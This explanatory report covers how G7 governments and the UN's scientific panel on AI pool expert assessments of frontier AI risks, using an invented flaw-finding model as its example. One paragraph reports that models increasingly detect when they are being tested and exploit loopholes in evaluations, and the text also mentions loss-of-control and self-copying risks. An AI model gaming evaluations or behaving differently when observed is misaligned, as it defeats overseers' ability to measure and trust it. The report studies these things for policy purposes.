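# How states pool expert knowledge about AI risks and carry it into standards and diplomacy: the case of the G7

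## What it takes to turn expert knowledge into international rules

Before governments can agree on common rules for a technology that crosses borders, their officials need a roughly shared understanding of what it does and what could go wrong with it. For climate change, much of that understanding comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists review published research and governments approve the summary. Several newer bodies are attempting something similar for artificial intelligence (AI), and governments have not settled which of them to rely on. The need for a shared understanding is greatest for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because few people outside the companies that build them know in detail what they can do.

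A scientific assessment is a report in which experts weigh existing evidence on a question for policymakers, without running new experiments and usually without telling governments what to do. A regulation is law, and a company that breaks it can face a penalty. A technical standard is a published specification of requirements or methods that the members of a standards body have agreed on, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. For car brakes, an assessment might conclude that worn pads cause a certain share of crashes. A regulation might require every new car to stop within a set distance, and a standard would specify the road surface, speed and load for measuring that distance.

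### Five steps and one invented finding

Turning expert knowledge into international rules takes five steps: collecting evidence, evaluating it, updating it, carrying it into diplomatic texts, and turning it into technical standards. To illustrate these steps, suppose a company is testing an unreleased model, and its engineers notice that it is unusually good at finding software flaws. In one week, it finds forty previously unknown flaws in a file-transfer program that hospitals and banks use. Such a model could help the program's makers repair it, but it could also help criminals break in.

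At first only the company knows the result, so the first step is to collect evidence. Officials might learn of the result because the company tells them, because a government laboratory tests the model itself, or because hospitals start reporting attacks after the release. Each source is partial. The company has the test logs, while the hospitals know about the break-ins but probably not which tool the attackers used. One way to combine these sources is for every government to gather its own evidence and send it to a central body, which collates the reports and asks follow-up questions. The World Health Organization monitors epidemic risks this way, and according to the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025), the international agencies for civil aviation and atomic energy use similar arrangements. The central body needs few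 resources of its own, but the method works less well where a government has nobody able to test a model.

A count of forty flaws means little until experts know how many of them an attacker could exploit, how much the engineers helped, and whether an older tool would have found the same ones. The experts would then write down a judgement and their confidence in it, for example that the model probably lets a person with modest training do work that used to need a specialist. The judgements on general-purpose AI in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) went through several rounds of review. Outside specialists read early drafts. A panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations then read a consolidated draft, as did senior researchers and reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers kept full discretion over the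 content and made no specific policy recommendations.

Suppose the assessment of the flaw-finding model comes out in March. By June the makers of the file-transfer program have repaired all forty flaws, and a second company has released a model with the same skill at a tenth of the price. The March assessment now overstates the risk to that program and understates the risk to all the others. Updating it takes administrative as well as scientific work, because someone needs the authority to revise a published judgement and the officials who relied on the old version need to hear about the change.

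Diplomats from several countries then negotiate wording, based on the assessment, that all of them can accept. The result might be a sentence in which ministers recognise that frontier AI models can speed up the discovery of software flaws, and promise to share information about serious incidents. That sentence would leave out the assessment's figure of forty, its level of confidence and the conditions of the test, but it would add a promise that the scientists had no power to make.

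Negotiated texts sometimes keep the precision of the expert findings they draw on. In their communiqué, the leaders of the G7 (2022), a group of seven wealthy states, cited the IPCC's latest findings and stressed the urgency of cutting global greenhouse gas emissions by around 43 per cent by 2030, relative to 2019. It probably helped that governments, including their own, had already approved the summary of those findings, as the IPCC's procedure requires.

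An engineer still can't run a test based only on a promise to share information. A committee at a body such as the International Organization for Standardization would first have to decide which programs the model searches, how many attempts it gets, which other tools it may use, and what counts as a flaw. The text should be specific enough that two laboratories following it get roughly the same result. The committee might also specify how long a developer should wait between warning a program's makers and releasing the model. If a legislature later requires developers to follow that standard, the voluntary method becomes legally binding.

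These steps do not always come in this order. A diplomatic meeting can prompt the collecting and evaluating. In 2023, for example, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the assessment that Bengio now chairs. Engineers may also start drafting a standard while scientists still disagree about the finding it is based on.

### Why AI is hard to assess

Much of the best evidence about frontier AI models is private. Companies hold the test results, usage data and records of misuse, and they have commercial reasons not to share them. Disclosure helps only up to a point. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) warns that competition, legal worries and conflicts of interest can influence what a company chooses to share. The company in the invented case might publicise the forty flaws to show off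 its product or keep quiet about them for fear of a lawsuit, and either way outsiders would have only the evidence it chose to release.

AI assessors also can't rely on peer review as much as assessors in most fields do. In peer review, other specialists check a paper before a journal publishes it, but AI researchers often publish important work without this check because the field moves faster than journals do. Requiring peer review would exclude much of the newest research, so an assessment team that wants to include that research has to do more of the checking itself.

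Expert assessments of AI can also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December 2026 agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so an official who read the report then would have badly underestimated them. But the report had described the direction of change correctly, which suggests that the trends in an annual assessment may stay accurate longer than its estimates of current capabilities.

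Tests of AI models have become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and more often exploit loopholes in an evaluation. A model might therefore show few flaws in the laboratory and many more after release. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. An assessment cannot remove that dilemma, but it can help officials judge how uncertain the evidence is.

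### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

Officials use some assessments and ignore others, and scientific quality explains only part of the difference. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) proposed that information is likely to influence decisions only if it is salient, credible and legitimate. They developed the idea in a journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), and it is now commonly used to judge scientific advice.

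Information has relevance, also called salience, when it bears on a choice that somebody actually faces. It has little relevance if it arrives after the decision. It is credible when it meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. Most officials cannot check this themselves, so they tend to judge by who took part and which organisations stood behind the work. The process is legitimate when the people affected see it as fair, unbiased and respectful of their interests. All three qualities depend on the audience, so a panel of American and British engineers might be credible in Washington but have little legitimacy in Nairobi.

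A serious shortfall in any one of the three can cause an assessment to fail. Cash and colleagues give the example of the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which addressed questions that held little interest for its main intended readers, the parties to the biodiversity convention, and they largely ignored it. The IPCC had a different problem in its early years, when participants from developing countries began to object that the process included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

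Efforts to strengthen one quality can also weaken another, as the IPCC's later practice shows. Representatives of 195 governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line. This gives the summary unusual legitimacy and makes it easier for governments to build the findings into their policies. But the whole cycle typically takes five to seven years, according to Pouget and colleagues, and critics have accused the panel of softening its predictions for the sake of compromise. The process therefore gains legitimacy but loses some relevance and, if the critics are right, some credibility. The delay is perhaps acceptable in climate policy, but an assessment of the flaw-finding model on the same timetable would reach ministers years after the model had gone out of use.

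Cash and colleagues drew their evidence from fields such as water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries. Researchers have since used much the same criteria to study health advice, for example in *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*. These studies do not prove that the scheme fits AI, where a handful of companies own much of the data and rival states see a security interest. Cash and colleagues also hold that each quality has a minimum level, but they do not say what it is, and they expect it to vary from issue to issue. The three qualities are best treated as questions to ask about any proposed arrangement.

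### The G7 and its texts

The G7 consists of the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Canada. Six of them held the first summit at Rambouillet in France in 1975, after an oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. The European Union attends every summit but never holds the presidency, because, as Malay Mail (2026) explains, it is a bloc of 27 countries and not a single nation. The group has no founding treaty, no permanent secretariat and no legal powers, so it cannot pass a law or fine a company. Its members have to carry out whatever they agree through their own governments.

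The G7 presidency changes hands each calendar year, with France holding it in 2026 and the United States in 2027. The presiding country sets the agenda, hosts the leaders' summit, and organises and resources the ministerial and technical meetings. Work proceeds in tracks, each under one set of ministers, such as digital, finance or foreign affairs. The French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026) lists seven tracks and almost 60 working groups for France's year. A finding about software flaws could easily concern three or four tracks at once, and the G7 has no permanent office to pass it between them. The lack of permanent bodies can also hamper work that has to continue from one presidency to the next, according to Maremonti (2024) in *The G7 and AI Governance*.

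G7 texts differ in how far they commit the members. A leaders' statement, often called a communiqué, commits them most. Warren and Koch (2025), in *G7/8 Documents by Type, 1975–2024*, define it as a text that all the leaders negotiated and agreed by consensus. Scholars of the G7 sometimes call its promises binding, by which they mean politically binding. A leader who breaks one may be embarrassed at the next summit, but no court will hear the case.

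A ministerial declaration comes next. The ministers of one track adopt it jointly. For example, the digital ministers' declaration of May 2026 opens with "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers", and a few lines later the ministers state what they "committed to" (G7, 2026). Ministers have narrower authority than leaders, since a digital minister cannot normally make promises for the finance ministry.

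The weakest of the three is a chair's statement, which the presidency issues on its own responsibility. Warren and Koch note that in a chair's summary, the equivalent text at leaders' summits, the chair may express views that not every participant agreed to. The digital ministers' meeting of 20 October 2026 ended with a chair's statement on the security of frontier AI models. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, points out the statement's careful wording that members "were able to consider" several ways of coordinating more closely, including a dedicated high-level group. The ministers had not decided to create the group, a commitment that a declaration could have included.

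A chair's text does not always mean that a negotiation failed. Koch (2017), in *Have the G7 or G8 Leaders Ever Agreed Not to Issue a Communiqué?*, knew of no summit at which the leaders had prepared a declaration, failed to agree on it and issued a chair's summary instead. Still, the other members have not put their names to such a text, and a later government can disregard it with little consequence.

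The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy states, supplies the G7 with analysis and some continuity between presidencies. G7 ministers called it their "knowledge partner" in Montréal in December 2025 (G7, 2025). The OECD also helps run the questionnaire in which developers voluntarily report how they apply the code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work on advanced AI since 2023.

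People disagree about who should lead in gathering and judging knowledge about AI. Some favour the United Nations, where all 193 member states have a seat and a panel of 40 researchers has already released a first assessment (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). Others would rather trust independent scientists, who can publish every year without asking governments to approve each line. Supporters of government testing institutes put more weight on direct access, because institute staff can examine a model themselves instead of waiting for someone to publish. Still others would start with a small group of allied states such as the G7, arguing that a few like-minded governments can share sensitive information and reach agreement sooner than the whole world can.

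## How the G7 has gathered and used knowledge about AI

The G7's members have been looking for a reliable source of expert knowledge about AI since 2018. They first planned a scientific panel, and later relied on the OECD, questionnaires, and groups of officials who each handle one part of the subject. None of these is a panel of scientists that regularly assesses what frontier AI models can do.

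### A panel that became a partnership

In December 2018, Canada, which held the G7 presidency that year, and France, which took over in 2019, announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. It was inspired by the IPCC, and French president Emmanuel Macron had already called for an equivalent for AI. The United States stayed out until May 2020, partly because American officials thought the panel would duplicate the OECD's work and might lead to rules that slowed companies down. The panel began work a month after the United States joined, with 15 founding members and a new name, the Global Partnership on AI.

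Experts from universities, companies, trade unions and civil society supplied the knowledge. They sat in four working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Centres in Montréal and Paris supported their projects, and the OECD hosted the secretariat. A council of ministers from the member countries set the general direction.

The working groups mostly ran practical projects and wrote reports on particular topics. No one was responsible for reviewing all the evidence and telling governments how confident experts were in each conclusion, so little of the resemblance to the IPCC remained. Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line, which ties them to the findings. No similar procedure tied ministers to the working groups' findings, so they could act on the reports or ignore them.

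In July 2024 the members merged the partnership with the OECD's own work on AI. The partnership kept its name, and countries outside the OECD continued to take part on equal terms. The merger brought the experts closer to the committees in which officials draft the OECD's guidance on AI, but the partnership was no longer a separate source of advice. Two years later, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) mentioned it once in their Paris declaration, as the channel through which the OECD supports a questionnaire for AI companies.

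### The Hiroshima AI Process

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, and adopted an action plan for making their different national approaches to AI work together. According to a summary by Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府), they wanted more kinds of participants in the writing of international standards and planned to work with the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and UNESCO. They also recognised an urgent need to take stock of what generative AI, which produces text, images or code, would mean for their countries. At the Hiroshima summit a month later, the G7 leaders told ministers to set up a process for doing so, again with help from the OECD and the partnership.

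The OECD did most of the analysis. It sent members a questionnaire about the opportunities and risks they saw in generative AI, considered their answers alongside other available evidence, and published a report in September 2023. Members' main concerns included disinformation, intellectual property and privacy. The report came out quickly, less than four months after the summit, but governments' answers to a questionnaire mainly reflect what they already believe, and the OECD did not test any models for the report.

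On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders welcomed eleven guiding principles and a longer code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should check for dangers before and after release, such as models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or copy themselves. They should also publish what their systems can and cannot do, and share information about incidents. Much of this resembled promises that leading American companies had made to the White House in July, so the OECD's report was probably only one source for the code, and perhaps not the main one. A good deal of the detail seems to have come from the companies' existing practice.

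The G7 went from gathering knowledge to writing the code in a few steps, but nobody could tell whether developers followed it. Italy's presidency in 2024 and Canada's in 2025 worked on this problem through the Reporting Framework, a voluntary questionnaire for companies.

### The turn towards adoption in 2025

By the Kananaskis summit of June 2025, the G7 leaders' interest had shifted to learning how to get more AI into use, and their statement was about AI for prosperity. Canada launched a "GovAI Grand Challenge", with a series of short "Rapid Solution Labs" to look for ways around the obstacles to using AI in public services. The leaders also created the G7 AI Network, which draws on AI specialists already working in government, to plan how successful projects could grow and to build a catalogue of open-source tools that members could share.

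The specialists in this network supplied knowledge from their own offices, evaluated it among themselves and shared it with other offices. They needed no outside panel because an official who has tried to introduce an AI system in a tax office knows more about doing so than most professors. The G7 leaders also promised to support small and medium-sized firms, on condition that the AI these firms adopt respects personal data and intellectual property.

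In Montréal that December, the industry, digital and technology ministers put growth first as well. According to the Japanese translation of their declaration (G7, 2025), they were to promote AI that drives innovation and benefits people while reducing its harmful side effects. The G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), issued the same day, answered the leaders' request from Kananaskis with actions for firms, business associations and policymakers.

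The G7's work on small firms is a good example of knowledge being carried from one presidency to the next. Under Italy, members produced a report on what helps and hinders small firms in using AI. An OECD classification of adopters and the Montréal blueprint followed under Canada. Under France, members and the OECD developed a tool for firms to assess their own readiness, and G7 digital ministers planned to offer it to all companies on a training website. It probably helped that small firms have little reason to hide how they use a chatbot and that no member government objects to their becoming more productive. Evidence about dangerous AI capabilities is harder to get and much harder to agree on.

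By the end of 2025 the G7's digital ministers were mostly gathering knowledge about AI adoption, while its finance specialists continued to follow some of the risks. In October 2025 the G7 Cyber Expert Group, in which financial authorities share expertise, published a statement on AI (G7 CEG, 2025). It encouraged governments to monitor developments, including AI agents, to work with companies and academics, and to address new cybersecurity risks early.

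### The Paris declaration of May 2026

France brought security back to the digital ministers' agenda. When they met in Paris on 29 May 2026, "promoting secure AI" was the first of four themes. The OECD also took part, and Brazil, India, Kenya, South Korea and Switzerland attended as guests, according to the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026).

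In their declaration, the G7 ministers recognised risks from design flaws and cybersecurity weaknesses, and the danger that malicious actors might use AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They also wanted governments to understand advanced AI, as part of what they called a "pro-innovation approach" to these risks.

Their main plan for improving that understanding was a round of talks meant to make AI risk assessment frameworks easier to understand and compare. Such a framework is a set of rules for deciding how dangerous a model is and what should be done about it. Suppose two governments examine the flaw-finding model from the previous section. One rates it by the worst damage it could do and calls the risk severe. The other rates it by how much it adds to the tools criminals already have and calls the risk moderate. Both may have done careful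 work, but a minister who sees only the two labels will think the experts disagree about the facts.

The ministers wanted to involve two existing bodies, the OECD and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government institutes that test AI models. This was a sensible choice, since the institutes know how to run tests and the OECD knows how to compare national policies. But the ministers did not specify what the result should be or set a date for it. They committed to starting discussions, and gave "driving adoption of AI" as one of the purposes.

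Other parts of the declaration drew on more finished work by outside experts. The ministers' paper on AI openness was an attempt to settle what people mean when they call a model "open". The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation that maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, helped develop the paper, and an OECD discussion paper set out the benefits of openness. Inria, the French national institute for digital science, led a policy paper on AI agents. The ministers also planned for national experts to keep discussing how to detect AI-generated content, and France was offering an open-source tool that combines several detectors.

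There were therefore enough experts in Paris, but each group worked on its own topic, and the ministers did not yet have common findings to cite on the most serious risks.

### Evian and the contrast with global imbalances

The G7 leaders met at Evian in mid-June. Their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), dated 17 June, is mostly about the world economy and has one paragraph on frontier AI. In it, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to further discuss AI's opportunities and risks, including its effects on the financial sector, productivity and jobs, with financial supervisors, global financial institutions and technology companies. They asked the cyber expert group to improve information sharing and identify good practices "as appropriate", and encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and the other G7 groups.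 According to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, the leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme at the summit that would give other countries access to advanced American models.

These requests referred the subject to people with authority over banks. They also meant much of the knowledge would come from companies with a stake in the conclusions. The leaders asked for no report and named no independent experts to check what the companies told the ministers.

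The leaders had far more analysis to draw on when the same statement turned to global imbalances. These are large and lasting gaps between what countries earn from the rest of the world and what they pay to it. After the Kananaskis summit, finance ministers and central bank governors began to assess what drives these gaps and what risks they create. The leaders credited the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the OECD, the G20 and a G7 Academic Experts Group convened by the French presidency with deepening their understanding. They mentioned scenarios for how the imbalances might unwind, and policy recommendations.

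The leaders then agreed that countries with large surpluses should strengthen demand at home, for instance through better social safety nets, and that countries with large deficits should save more and bring their public finances under control. They asked the IMF and the OECD to monitor and report on how policies in the major economies contribute to the problem. It took about a year to get from a first assessment to agreed advice, with arrangements for updating it.

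As France did with economic imbalances, a G7 presidency can bring outside academics into a leaders' text within months, even without a permanent secretariat. The Evian statement contains no equivalent for AI, and creating one would take more than appointing some AI professors. Economists have studied imbalances for decades, the figures are public, and the IMF already has the job of examining its members' economies. An academic group on frontier AI would start with much less, because companies hold most of the important data and the methods of measurement are still unsettled. It would also need members who could keep test results confidential.

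### Canada's proposal

Canada wanted a new international organisation to tackle AI safety. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September 2026 that he had spoken with G7 counterparts that day about establishing one (Karadeglija 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). An organisation with its own staff could keep working when the presidency changes hands, which the G7's ministerial meetings cannot do. But its founders would have to agree on who pays for it, who may join and what companies must disclose to it. Canada had already negotiated questions of this kind for the Global Partnership on AI, which launched about a year and a half after it was announced and resembled the IPCC less than its founders had imagined.

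### The chair's statement of 20 October 2026

The digital ministers met again four weeks later, this time online, to follow up on Paris and Evian. Their agenda had two items, AI security and the protection of minors online. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined for the second item only, so the G7 members and the OECD discussed AI security without them. The French presidency then issued its chair's statement on the security of frontier AI models. 春夏冬 describes the text in detail, using the provisional translation by Japan's communications ministry.

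The presidency divided the risks into two groups. The first comes from the models themselves and includes cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct or stop a system. The second comes from people who misuse the models for malicious cyber activity or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. The presidency also recognised that the opportunities and risks are global because the models are developed, used and felt across borders.

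The notable addition is loss of control, which the ministers had not mentioned in May, when they wrote more mildly of "design flaws". The idea was not entirely new to the G7, since the Hiroshima code of 2023 already covered models that copy themselves. But the stronger wording appears only in a chair's statement, so it is unclear whether all the members would have signed a declaration naming this risk.

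The passage on what companies should do has changed less. The ministers discussed measures that providers of frontier AI models could take at every stage of development, including before and during release, to identify, assess and reduce risks. This is very close to the first of the Hiroshima principles, despite three years of rapid progress in AI. The advice may have been sound from the start. It was also so general that new evidence could hardly contradict it, and it included little about which tests developers should run.

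The presidency went further on information sharing than the ministers had in May. It said G7 members needed a coordinated and convergent approach to understanding and identifying the risks and incidents connected with frontier AI models, and to sharing information about them. "Convergent" here means that approaches grow more alike without becoming identical. For example, Germany and Japan might use similar criteria for what counts as a serious incident, so that each can understand the other's warnings. The October statement dealt with how governments share such information with each other, while the 2023 code had dealt with how developers share it. The statement did not require governments to share information.

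The presidency proposed to draw on existing work, with the voluntary cooperation of developers and independent experts. It listed national agencies and several international sources:

- the International Network, for the science of testing
- standards bodies, in particular ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission at world level, and ETSI and CEN-CENELEC in Europe
- the OECD's working party on AI governance
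- the Hiroshima Reporting Framework, for what companies disclose about their own practices

Together these sources cover most of the steps from evidence to standards. But each has its own members, timetable and purpose, and the presidency did not ask any of them to combine the results into one judgement.

According to 春夏冬, this approach gives Japan a political advantage. A new organisation would start a contest over its design and leadership, whereas Japan can bring the Hiroshima process, which it began and still helps run, directly into an arrangement built on existing work. Japan's communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, told the meeting that the process should respond quickly to new risks and offered to cooperate on risk assessment and information sharing. Other members may have had similar reasons to prefer existing sources, in which case the choice depended on who runs those sources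 as well as on the quality of their evidence.

France made a more ambitious proposal at the same meeting, for an international platform for scientific cooperation on the risks young people face online. The digital ministers had already noted France's plan for discussions on a scientific initiative in May. In 2026 the G7 thus had academic experts for global imbalances and a proposed scientific platform for young people's safety online, but nothing similar of its own for frontier AI.

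### Four channels and a possible fifth group

The presidency also listed the G7's existing channels for the subject. There are four of them, and they meet under different ministers.

The digital and technology working group prepares the digital ministers' meetings, and so deals with AI policy in general. The cybersecurity working group brings together national cybersecurity agencies. The cyber expert group consists of specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities, and under France's presidency it belongs to the finance track. The Ise-Shima Cyber Group, named after the Japanese venue of the 2016 summit, belongs to the foreign ministers' track and deals with cyber diplomacy.

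The cybersecurity agencies have produced the most technical result so far. According to a later statement by the G7 (2026), they published the minimum elements of a software bill of materials for AI in May 2026, after Germany and Italy had negotiated the text. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, like the ingredients on a food label. If researchers find a flaw in one component, an organisation with such a list can quickly check whether its own systems contain it. Work on the document began under Canada's presidency, so the agencies too can continue a task from one year to the next. It helped that the negotiators work on the problem every day.

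A serious incident would involve several G7 groups. If criminals used the flaw-finding model against banks and hospitals in several countries, the digital group would be the natural place to discuss the model and its developer. The cybersecurity agencies would know which programs needed repair. Financial authorities would be the first to hear from the banks, and diplomats would have to deal with any government suspected of helping the attackers. Each group would have only some of the information, so at present an official who wanted all of it would have to ask all four.

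The ministers took no decision on the dedicated high-level group, which would make it easier to coordinate across the tracks. According to 春夏冬, the presidency was thinking partly of serious, fast-moving developments in frontier AI that affect several sectors at once.

Such a group could save days in a crisis, because senior officials can commit their governments in a way that technical staff cannot. It could also give the International Network or the OECD a single place to send urgent findings. But senior officials have little time and rarely have technical training, so the group would depend on evidence from others. As described, it would coordinate the tracks and would not evaluate models or weigh research. If companies gave the four channels poor information, this fifth group would receive the same poor information sooner. Members would also need to prepare at home. 春夏冬 points out that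 Japan would need an arrangement between several ministries to participate fully from the start.

### From October to the American presidency

The finance track's plans in October 2026 included tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through their response to an imagined crisis. The cyber expert group had run a similar exercise in April 2024, on a large cyberattack affecting financial systems across the G7. Officials learn things from exercises that they do not learn from reports, such as whom they would need to call, which information they may legally share, and where two authorities each assume that the other will act. Exercises show little about how likely the crisis is, and they are only as realistic as the scenario, so the finance track will still need someone who knows what current AI models can do.

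Some of the follow-up was bilateral. Japan and France held a regular policy dialogue on digital technology in Tokyo on 5 November, their first in almost two years, and AI security was one of four topics, according to 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論* (2026). Japan had led the G7's work on the subject in 2023 and France in 2026, so a common position could be useful after France hands over the presidency.

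France also worked outside the G7, joining Canada, four other countries and ten companies in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes the signatories' shared interest in advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or the United States.

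The Paris Call has an advantage over the October statement because some of the companies that hold the evidence have signed it. It also shows the drawback of moving ahead without every G7 member. The United States is home to the leading developers of frontier AI models, and an alert system without its government would miss much of what American agencies learn from those developers.

The G7's foreign ministers met in Paris on 9 and 10 November and adopted a joint declaration (G7 foreign ministers, 2026). They warned that malicious actors could use AI for cyberattacks and crime, and called for stronger security in how governments manage the technology, according to Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026). All the members adopted this text, as they had the digital ministers' declaration in May, so two sets of G7 ministers formally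 recognised the risk of malicious use in 2026. This risk is probably the easiest to agree on, because ministers do not have to judge whether a developer's own product might behave dangerously.

The United States takes over the G7 presidency on 1 January 2027 and will decide which of these efforts continue. In their May declaration, the G7 digital ministers welcomed the American presidency in a single sentence and gave it no task on AI. The talks on comparable risk frameworks have no fixed end point. If the members do not agree on the high-level group before France's presidency ends, the United States will make that decision too.

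## The view that the United Nations should lead

Most of the world's governments will have no say in what the United States decides for the G7 in 2027. For people who want the United Nations to lead, this is the main reason not to leave the assessment of AI to a small group. They argue that every country should help create the body that judges the evidence, because companies in two countries build most frontier AI models but people everywhere live with the results. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar argument in Shanghai in July 2026, according to UN News' *Guterres* (2026). Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Kawamori, in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, that no country can deal with the technology on its own.

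Supporters also expect outsiders to suspect that a small group's findings serve its own interests. Suppose the G7 published a finding that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are too dangerous to release. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, while American companies sell most of the leading closed ones. An official in Nairobi who relies on open models might reasonably wonder whether the G7 was protecting the public or its own firms. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reached a related conclusion, that developers of open-weight models can do almost nothing about misuse once they release a model. But the official has much less reason to suspect a commercial motive there, because two Chinese scientists helped write the report and it also describes useful work that open models do in farming and medicine.

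A global body may also notice evidence that others would miss, such as problems that a laboratory testing only in English would not find. The Panel reports that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. In Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

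### How the UN Panel works

In September 2024, UN members committed to creating a scientific panel and a yearly policy meeting on AI as part of the Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on digital cooperation. The UN General Assembly set out the detailed rules in August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

Under the resolution, the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly appoints for three years. The first call drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to a notice by the United Nations (2026). The Secretary-General must look for expertise in AI and related fields, balance regions and genders, and consider governments' nominations. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. The current members come from 37 countries, and nine members are from G7 states.

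Members serve in a personal capacity, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and must continue to do so if appointed. Disclosing an interest does not disqualify anyone. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) mentions that one member, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba Cloud. People with such careers know things that academics do not, but outsiders may be unable to judge how serious a conflict of interest is, because the resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures.

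The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report. The Panel can set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. Each year it must produce a summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that members may describe a policy's likely effects but not recommend it. The Panel can also produce shorter thematic briefs. The co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

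The resolution provided no new money. The UN provides staff from existing resources, and the Panel says contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund made its first report possible.

### How states voted

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States could have forced a vote, as it did that day on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. In the same debate, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, called for developing countries to be fully included in shaping AI governance.

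The American position had hardened by 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost it 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

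America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China, according to the Inquirer. The United States is therefore at odds with the rest of the G7 over the UN Panel, and it is next to hold the group's presidency.

### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa said at the launch that the members had written it in about a month and a half, according to a transcript by the United Nations. It covers seven domains:

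- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The members' central finding on frontier AI is that capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. Government experts, for instance, mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The members also found that AI development is highly concentrated. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15 per cent. They further found that access to AI tools gives a country little influence over how companies build them, which is probably the finding that matters most to developing countries. According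 to UN figures in the report, 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

The report includes a real counterpart to the invented flaw-finding model. Members describe how new models, culminating in Anthropic's Mythos, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from between 20 and 30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. The references for this episode are mostly publications by Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes Firefox. The resolution gives the Panel no right to test a model or demand a company's records, so a seat for every country did not give its members better access to the original evidence.

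### The climate panel as a model

The closest model for the UN Panel is the IPCC, whose reports involve many more people. Governments first agree on an outline. They and observer organisations then nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists elected by governments picks the authors. The 2021 volume on the physical science of climate had 234 authors.

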